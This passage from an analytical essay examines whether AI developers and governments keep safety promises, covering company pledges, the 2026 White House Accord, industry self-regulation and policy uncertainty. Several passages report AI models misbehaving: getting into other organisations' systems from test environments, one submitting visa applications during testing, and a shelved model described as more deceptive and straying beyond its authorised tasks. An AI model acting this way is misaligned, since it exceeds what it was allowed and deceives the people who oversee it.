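Pham and colleagues also doubt that a model's choices always reflect an understanding of the game. They quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not give this quiz to the seven models in the main comparison, and the larger ones would probably do far better.

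Even a model with better arithmetic could not stand in for a company, because a sentence in the prompt can set its willingness to take risks, while a company's comes from its owners, finances and staff. These results show how particular models respond to particular prompts, but they are not evidence of whether OpenAI or Google would trust a rival.

### From volunteers to companies

The experiments with volunteers are better evidence than the models, but the 100-point prize was worth only £2. A board with billions at stake would presumably notice the difference between a 60% and a 90% chance of losing everything, so the players' indifference to it may not extend to AI developers.

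The race was also short. Players finished the whole experiment in about 20 minutes, and nobody had to invest in safety for a benefit that would come years later. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a rival but not how distrust and delay combine, which is central to the claim about long-term safety.

Companies differ from individuals in ways that could change the result in either direction. A person who breaks a promise may feel guilty, and much of the benefit of talking in these experiments depends on such feelings. In a company, the manager who made a promise may have left by the time somebody else breaks it. But companies have lawyers, regular contact with their rivals and reputations that outlast a single race, while the volunteers faced an anonymous opponent they would never knowingly meet again.

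The biggest difference between the experiment and AI development is who bears the harm. Unsafe players risked only their own earnings, and more than half of all choices were still Unsafe. A developer bears only part of the harm, so its temptation is stronger. Players could also avoid a setback by losing, since only a winner or a tied player could suffer one. In the 90% group, the theoretically stable strategy was to start Safe and then copy the rival, which kept a player half a step behind an Unsafe opponent and out of danger. Falling behind a careless rival would not protect a company if the rival's AI caused a catastrophe.

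## Which safety promises AI developers have kept

The volunteers in the race experiment could see every choice their rival had made. An AI developer can judge whether its rivals have kept their promises only from what those rivals choose to disclose and what journalists find out.

### How to score a promise

People can check whether an AI developer kept a promise to take a specific safety measure by a set date, but they can't show that it broke a promise only to take safety seriously.

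To judge whether a company kept a pledge, outsiders need the pledge to name a specific action, a date and the models it covers. They also need some way to see what the company did. They can check whether it published a promised report, but they can see very little of how it guards a model's weights, and describing those defences in detail would help thieves.

If a pledge passes both tests, the company has kept it, broken it or changed it in advance. Early notice of a change gives rivals time to adjust, although it doesn't help much if they have already spent two years on a project that relied on the old pledge. A change made days before the pledge takes effect is hardly better than a breach.

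How much a company gave up to keep a promise also matters, because keeping a promise that required little sacrifice is weak evidence that the company would keep one that required a lot.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined them in September. Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-made content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

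*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough attempt to score companies on these commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers independently searched what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The company got a point for each indicator for which they found enough evidence.

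| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. (Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the others had at least 15.)

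The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Early signatories averaged 69%, against about 45% for those who signed in September 2023. But six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, so signing early probably doesn't explain the higher scores. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done without promising anything.

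The companies scored highest on labelling AI-made content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of them didn't make audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three indicators. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but its company-by-company figures average 17%.) The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%.

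All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. OpenAI did not show this, although it ranked first overall.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not how well they performed. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero for security. The researchers acknowledge this, and argue that companies could usually say more about their public promises without harm.

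The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The commitments were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 judgements.

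A later index suggests that disclosure has since worsened. Academics, including some of the same researchers, compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how open they are about building and releasing models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in December 2025. The questions changed between the two editions, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much disclosure declined.

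### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish a framework explaining how they would do this.

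That last promise is easy to check, since companies had to publish a specific document by a set date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit began. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the final days before the deadline. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were among the original 16 signatories. The signatories missing from the list included the French company Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu, and Inflection.

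One of the ten was Elon Musk's company xAI, which had published only a draft. The draft covered unspecified future models, and xAI said it would issue a revised version within three months. It missed that second deadline in May 2025, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, and published the finished framework in August.

A company can meet the Seoul pledge's deadline by publishing a framework, even a poor one. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues used 65 criteria to score twelve frameworks against risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies also pledged to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. This promise matters most to a rival, but each company sets its own threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

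### Computing power for long-term research

OpenAI made a much more expensive promise in July 2023. It set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the next four years. This is a rare public promise to fund work that brings benefits only years later.

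The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never given it close to 20%.

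OpenAI's 20% pledge was less precise than it looked. It applied to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge was worth 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly over the four years. If the company later had 500 units a year, those five would be 1% of its annual total. Fortune's sources said that even people at OpenAI were unsure how to calculate the 20%.

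Outsiders couldn't see how much the team received, and the dispute became public only through the departures. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still supply the full amount to other safety researchers, but on the available evidence it broke the promise. A rival that took the pledge as proof that OpenAI was investing heavily in long-term safety would have been wrong for months without knowing it.

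### Reports that came late

Disputes over model reports are more common, though less dramatic. In the 2023 commitments, developers promised to publish reports on significant new models, covering their abilities, limits and safety tests. A report published weeks after launch is of little use to people deciding in the meantime whether to rely on the model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report on it about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it hadn't published a report at first because the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, TIME reported. Those commitments include openness but set no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so the accusation is hard to prove.

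OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need one. As *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes, the July 2023 version of the pledge covered models more powerful than the "current" industry frontier, and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on what "current" means. GPT-4.1 was probably covered if it means July 2023, but not if it means the day of release.

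Three months later xAI launched Grok 4, which it presented as the best model in the world, and took about six weeks to publish a report. The company had signed the Seoul commitments but not the 2023 ones.

### Promises kept at some cost

Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are the best-documented case of a developer keeping a safety promise. Since 2023, the company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to apply stronger protections to any model that could give serious help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it switched on the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

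Delaying the decision would have been easy, since the evidence was ambiguous and the safeguards cost money and sometimes block harmless questions. Outsiders could check some of the safeguards by trying to get forbidden answers out of the model, but they couldn't check the improved protection of the weights against theft.

Critics objected to the second part. Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic revised its policy so that the security standard no longer covered employees with certain kinds of access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic listed the change in its published policy, so it wasn't secret. It seems fair to say that Anthropic kept its promise about misuse, and kept the one about security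 after narrowing it.

OpenAI similarly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a model it had planned to release that October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

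This restraint was a significant sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a launch in a close race. The loss was limited, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also ran the tests and judged the results itself, so a rival learned that the company sometimes acts on a bad result, but not how bad a result has to be before it acts.

A day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, The New York Times published contrary evidence. It revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both reports can be accurate. The hacking may have made OpenAI stricter, in which case its conduct in September is a better guide to the future than its conduct before the hacking. But OpenAI may also have become stricter only while the public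 was watching.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The same series of incidents led to the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump published the accord the same day on his social network, Truth Social (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

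The text is short and carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
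2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

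The concern about break-ins came from experience. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. The companies deserve some credit for publishing facts that made them look bad.

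No law requires the companies to follow the Accord they signed. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and say they are committed to them either way.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all endorsed a slower pace just over two weeks earlier. Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) reports that Huang had spoken against the idea two days before they endorsed it. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described the leaders' statements as new commitments, but the document they later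 signed contains only the less contentious part of what they had endorsed.

One likely reason the Accord left out pacing is that it needed the signatures of both Amodei and Huang, and of a president who wanted no new rules. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same.

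The Accord is narrower and clearer than the commitments of 2023. The researchers who scored those earlier pledges recommended that future ones be precise, suit the companies that sign them and allow the public to check compliance. The Accord calls for identifiable things, such as an auditor and a board committee. It applies to five companies that compete to build leading models and to Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips. It does badly on public checking, because the auditors report to the company's own board and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings. A rival could learn that a company has an auditor but not whether the auditor found anything alarming.

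### What has happened since

The signatories had promised to do all this without saying when. In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It took its first action because a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

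On 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place.)

| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that monitors whether its models are safe | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
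| A public plan, with a timetable, for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum in-house standards that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A meeting at which an independent committee of the board reviews compliance (an aim only) | January 2027 |

In early December 2026 none of these dates had arrived, so nobody could yet say whether the companies were complying. But the dates let outsiders score what had been a general promise. They were set only nine weeks after the signing, whereas the 2023 commitments never had any dates.

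The companies could keep these promises and still disappoint. On the last item, they "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that tries and fails has kept its word. The required strictness of the minimum standards is unspecified. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

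### A precedent from the chemical industry

Chemical companies made a similar promise a generation earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required all its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes for running plants more safely and cleanly. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had no real penalties for those who fell short.

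King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced its members' toxic emissions. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's emissions with those of similar plants of the same size. Members tended to start out dirtier than other companies in their line of business. They then improved no faster than non-members, and some of the results suggest that they improved more slowly.

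A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found even worse results. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Both studies are consistent with the idea that careless companies joined to benefit from a good reputation while relying on other members to earn it.

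But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership cut accidents by more than two thirds. So the programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI pledges follow the same pattern, companies will keep the ones that protect their own products and neglect the ones whose benefits go to the public or to their rivals.

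Unlike the Accord, Responsible Care had no outside auditors in the 1990s. But researchers could test what chemical companies had promised because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not their owners had joined. This gave researchers a measure of harm that companies didn't choose, and plants outside the programme to compare with. People who score AI pledges mostly count documents because they have neither.

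### What a rival could reasonably infer

A developer could use compliance with the Seoul deadline to estimate how far to trust its rivals. A month after the deadline, 10 of the 16 original signatories (63%) were on METR's list, or nine (56%) if xAI's draft doesn't count. In the earlier illustration, a company needed 58% trust before holding back made sense, so its decision would depend on whether it counted that draft. The compliance rate also doesn't measure whether rivals would give up a lead, which is a much greater sacrifice than publishing a framework.

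Separate estimates for different companies and kinds of promise would be more useful than a single estimate. The leading developers usually produce promised documents on time, so a rival could reasonably put the probability that they will keep that kind of promise at 0.8 or 0.9. The rival could reasonably choose a much lower probability for a signatory like Inflection, or for a promise about something outsiders can't see, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety research.

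Outright breaches are rare. More often, a company keeps to a narrower reading of its pledge than outsiders expected. Google called its release "experimental", OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", and Anthropic's security standard left out certain employees. Each distinction is defensible on its own, but a rival that reads several of them will start to discount any pledge whose key terms are defined by the company making it, even if the rival doesn't think anyone is lying. Children in the marshmallow experiments became less patient with an adult who apologised and meant well, and a sensible company might respond to a well-meaning competitor in the same way.

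A rival could learn most from the few cases in which keeping a promise hurt the developer. OpenAI apparently didn't deliver the computing power it had promised, but it did shelve a model. Anthropic switched on its promised safeguards and later withdrew a pledge to pause. These cases are too few to estimate how often developers keep such promises, but they are enough to rule out both complete trust and complete cynicism.

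All of these promises were about what a company would do by itself. None of the leading developers has yet signed a dated commitment to slow down alongside the others, so there is no record of how they behave under one. The Accord's deadlines won't provide that record either, since a company can meet the first one by signing a contract with an auditor. Rivals would learn far more about a company if it delayed a launch because of an auditor's bad report while a competitor was about to release something just as good.

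## Whether governments' promises on AI can be relied on

A company that delays a launch because of an auditor's bad report can't stop competitors from releasing their models, but a government can. Developers will account for that power in their plans only if they expect governments to use it and to keep using it for long enough.

### What a developer would need

A government could help a careful developer most by making a rule that binds the developer's rivals. If every frontier developer has to run the same safety tests, no company gains a lead by skipping them. The rule also has to last, because a developer that starts a five-year research programme in response to a law that will reward the results needs that law to still be in force when the programme ends.

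Some safety measures require companies to agree on limits with one another, which competition law may forbid. The US Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" that it doesn't intend to challenge a joint plan. But the letter describes only the department's current intentions, and a state or a private plaintiff can still sue, so lasting permission would take an act of Congress.

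Limits in one country don't stop foreign developers, so the most ambitious plans, including Amodei's, also need an agreement between states and a way to check that each side complies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026, "Where we will need the help of our government is for international coordination" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026).

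Suppose a developer needs all four of these things and thinks each has an 85% chance of holding. If the chances are independent, the developer has a 52% chance of getting all four, below the 58% that the company in the earlier illustration needed. A government that keeps one promise is probably more likely to keep the others, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Many safety measures need only one or two of the four.

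### Why a sincere government might not follow through

A government can break a promise without lying or changing its goals. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. It could announce that it will never build dams there, but once the houses exist, protecting them is the best choice. People who foresee this build anyway, and army engineers later build the dams.

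Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Government promises on AI could have this problem. Suppose a government announces that in two years it will ban advanced models that lack a certain safeguard. Building the safeguard would cost the industry 3. If nobody builds it, leaving the models in use would cause an expected harm of 5, while banning them would cause the country a loss of 8 in services and competitiveness with foreign rivals.

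| What developers expect | What they do | What the government does two years later | Cost to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban | Build the safeguard | Has nothing to ban | 3 |
| The government will back down | Don't build it | Allows the models, because 5 is less than 8 | 5 |

Developers who can do this arithmetic will expect the government to back down. If the government could not back down, the country would save 2 and the ban would never be necessary.

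A government's threat to ban AI models that lack a safeguard is weak mainly when every developer ignores it. If even one company built the safeguard, customers could switch to its models, and banning the others might then do the country less harm than allowing them. How far a developer believes the threat therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

Promised rewards have a similar weakness, as Kydland and Prescott show with patents. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone can copy it, but few people would pay to develop inventions if they expected them to be freely copied. A government might promise careful AI developers some protection from lawsuits, then find it popular to withdraw that protection after the developers have spent money on safety.

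In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, the government in the second period takes everyone's first-period decisions as given and chooses the best policy from there. It therefore ignores how people's expectations of that policy affected those decisions. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause, and they recommend fixed rules over case-by-case judgement. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that without a binding rule, the public may come to treat official announcements as "cheap talk".

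### Changes of government

Time inconsistency would be a problem even if the same people governed forever, and elections add a second problem. A five-year safety project in the United States spans at least one presidential election. If a rule lasts only while one party holds the White House, and each election has an even chance of changing the party, the rule has a 50% chance of surviving one election and a 25% chance of surviving two.

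International agreements are vulnerable too. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026.

Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration affects people's decisions immediately, because it changes what they expect. For example, Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that investors sold $2.5 trillion of technology shares within days of the November 2026 midterm elections, which will give Democrats control of both chambers of Congress in January. Share prices respond to many things, so the sell-off doesn't isolate the effect of expected AI rules.

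In *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, Julio and Yook (2012) studied national elections in 48 countries and found that companies invested 4.8% less on average in election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions.

### Tying the ruler's hands

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes two ways a ruler can make promises believable. The ruler can build trust by behaving responsibly over time, or accept rules that prevent the ruler from breaking the promise. North and Weingast think the first method seldom lasts, because a ruler fighting for survival in a war cares much less about being able to borrow cheaply ten years later.

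Their main example is the English Crown. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan. His lenders then received no interest for several years and did not get their money back until 1628.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with money to lend. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament also began to set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

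Historians disagree about how much of this the reforms explain. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply with the same main title, Sussman and Yafeh found that lenders kept demanding a high risk premium for decades after 1688. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports that other critics date the most important reforms to before the Revolution, but he argues that a different set of constitutional changes mattered. Even by North and Weingast's figures, the government was still paying 14% interest five years after the Revolution. Lenders seem to have wanted a long record of repayment as well as good laws.

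An executive order on AI is closer to a promise by James I than to one by Parliament, since the next president can revoke it with a signature. An act of Congress is much harder to undo, but for the same reasons it is much harder to pass, and Congress has not yet passed a general AI law. Fear of losing a race with China could also affect a modern government as war affected the Stuarts, leading it to drop safety rules when the race is closest and the rules matter most.

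### What governments have done about AI

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026.

The record looks better when it includes Europe and the American states:

| Rule | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI safety | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
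| EU ban on eight AI practices | February 2025 | Began on time |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Began on time |
| EU powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Kept their date |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | August 2026 | The EU moved them to December 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | The EU moved them to August 2028 |
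| California's law on frontier developers | January 2026 | Began on time |
| Colorado's law on high-risk AI | February 2026 | The state delayed it, then replaced it with a narrower law from January 2027 |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated) gives missing technical standards as one reason. The European Commission had asked standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025, and published the first standard only in October 2026.

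Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU's AI Act demands too much of companies and that the EU has only given itself more time by postponing its rules. A company preparing for the new deadline of December 2027 now has to guess whether the EU will postpone the rules again. But the amendments that postponed them also banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act*).

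The postponed rules mostly concern how companies use AI in areas such as hiring and education. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) points out that the EU did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, or its own powers to enforce those duties. Of the four rules in the table aimed at developers of powerful models, only the American executive order failed.

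That record is better than the headlines suggest, but none of the four restricts how fast a developer may go. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* A developer can reasonably expect governments to keep disclosure rules like these, but has little evidence about whether they would keep a rule that delayed the whole industry by a year.

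### Washington against the states

California's law might not last either, because federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state rules on AI. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

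The president can't cancel a state law by himself. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California, which had passed more AI regulations than any other state, as the hardest hit.

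The states mostly ignored the threat. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois almost unanimously passed a bill requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no sign as of June that the White House had sued a state under the order or withheld any money. But Addicting Info reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law in April. Either way, the states gave less weight to a threat that might not be carried out, much as developers in the worked example would with a doubtful ban.

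### What the president has said

Developers looking for hints about future federal rules heard different things in the autumn of 2026. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September Trump was not against some guardrails. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy".

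Two weeks later he signed the Accord with six companies, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. In an interview reported on 9 November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," but he didn't want rules to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what level of safeguards he would accept.

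These statements are less contradictory than they seem. Apart from the posts of 14 September, Trump consistently opposed a slowdown, accepted some unspecified safeguards and worried about China. He didn't specify in any of these statements what a company would have to do or when, so a developer couldn't plan a safety programme around them even if it believed them all.

### How unreliable policy has changed investment

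Renewable energy is the closest test of how companies respond to doubtful government promises. Investors in a wind or solar farm spend most of the money at the start and earn it back over many years, often with government support. They therefore have to judge whether that support will last.

Kydland and Prescott pointed out that the effect of a tax credit for investment depends on how large people expect the credit to be in future. The American credit for wind power shows how uncertainty about a credit's future affects investment. Congress created it in 1992 and repeatedly renewed it for short periods, sometimes after it had lapsed. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that new wind capacity fell by 93% in 2000, 73% in 2002 and 77% in 2004, each time in the year after the credit ran out.

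The drop in 2013 is more revealing because the credit was available for almost the whole year, Congress having renewed it in the first days of January. Companies built 13,131 megawatts of wind power in 2012 and only 1,087 in 2013, a fall of 92%. Developers had hurried to finish projects before the credit expired and had few others ready to build.

In *Impact of Public Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, Barradale (2010) argues that these swings came more from doubt about the credit's renewal than from its loss. Wind developers and electricity companies struggled to agree on long-term prices when neither side knew whether the credit would return.

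But some of the lost construction had only shifted to a different year. Companies built an average of about 7,100 megawatts a year over 2012 and 2013, slightly more than in 2011. Doubt about the credit made investment stop and start, which is costly for factories and workers, but these figures don't show that it reduced the total amount built. An AI developer that postponed safety research until the rules were clear might also catch up later, unless dangerous models were developed before then.

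Spain broke a promise to solar investors before it expired. In 2007 it offered solar plants a high fixed price for their electricity for 25 years, and investors built about 2,700 megawatts in 2008 alone. As the cost grew, the government limited how much existing plants could receive, and in 2013 it replaced the promised prices with what it considered a reasonable return. Investors filed dozens of international arbitration claims. New solar construction almost stopped, but Spain had also ended support for new plants in 2012 and was in a deep recession, so the broken promise can't explain the whole decline.

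Comparing countries helps to separate these causes. *The Impact of Subsidy Retraction on European Renewable Energy Investments* (Sendstad et al., 2022) estimates that retroactive subsidy cuts lowered the rate of investment by about 45% for solar power and 16% for onshore wind.

*The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) compared American states that required electricity companies to use more renewable power. Some of these states had earlier passed laws opening their electricity markets to competition and then repealed them. Companies responded to the renewable rules with less investment in those states than in the others. Like the children in the experiment with the crayons and the marshmallow, they had apparently learned from one broken promise to doubt a different one. But the companies, unlike the children, were not assigned at random, and the states that repealed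 their laws may have differed in other ways.

Companies tend to invest less when government policy is uncertain. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) found that a doubling of policy uncertainty, as measured by an index based on newspaper articles, went with a fall of roughly 9% in American companies' investment. The effect was stronger for investments that are hard to reverse. Long-term safety research is hard to reverse because a company can't sell three years of unfinished work.

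*Measuring and Assessing the Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, an OECD study (Berestycki et al., 2022), found that investment fell when uncertainty about climate policy rose, especially in polluting industries. That finding is harder to apply to AI, because uncertainty can delay harmful investment as well as protective investment. A polluting company that is unsure about future rules may put off building a new factory as well as buying a cleaner furnace.

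These studies are much better evidence about companies than children's waiting times are. Companies changed how they spent large sums when they doubted a government, and the effects ranged from a few percent in election years to nearly half after retroactive cuts. The effect on an AI developer's safety budget is probably smaller. A solar farm that relies on a guaranteed price may lose most of its profit if the government withdraws the guarantee, whereas an AI developer has other reasons to spend on safety, including its reputation.

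AI companies kept building data centres through every policy reversal since 2023, so doubt about governments has not stopped them from investing. If it does affect them, it should reduce spending that pays off only if a rule lasts, but nobody appears to have measured whether it has.

### Companies that lobby for uncertainty

Wind and solar companies wanted the support they feared losing, whereas AI companies often campaign against the rules whose absence would give them a reason to cut safety work. Elon Musk's xAI brought the lawsuit against Colorado that the Justice Department joined. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. That August, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict state rules.

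A company that helps defeat a law can't very convincingly blame the government's unreliability for its low spending on safety. It may have wanted to spend less from the start. If so, low spending leads to uncertain policy rather than the reverse, and a simple correlation between the two would look the same in either case.

Some of this lobbying has a better justification. A company that must follow different rules in dozens of states may sincerely want one national law, which could be more predictable. But if Washington removes state laws at companies' request before Congress has agreed on a replacement, there will be a period with few rules and no certainty about what will follow.

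Developers also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic, which has complained about how slowly governments act, supported California's law before it passed. A developer in that position distrusts the government partly because it distrusts its rivals, whose lobbying adds to the uncertainty and makes it less likely that a law will ever bind them.

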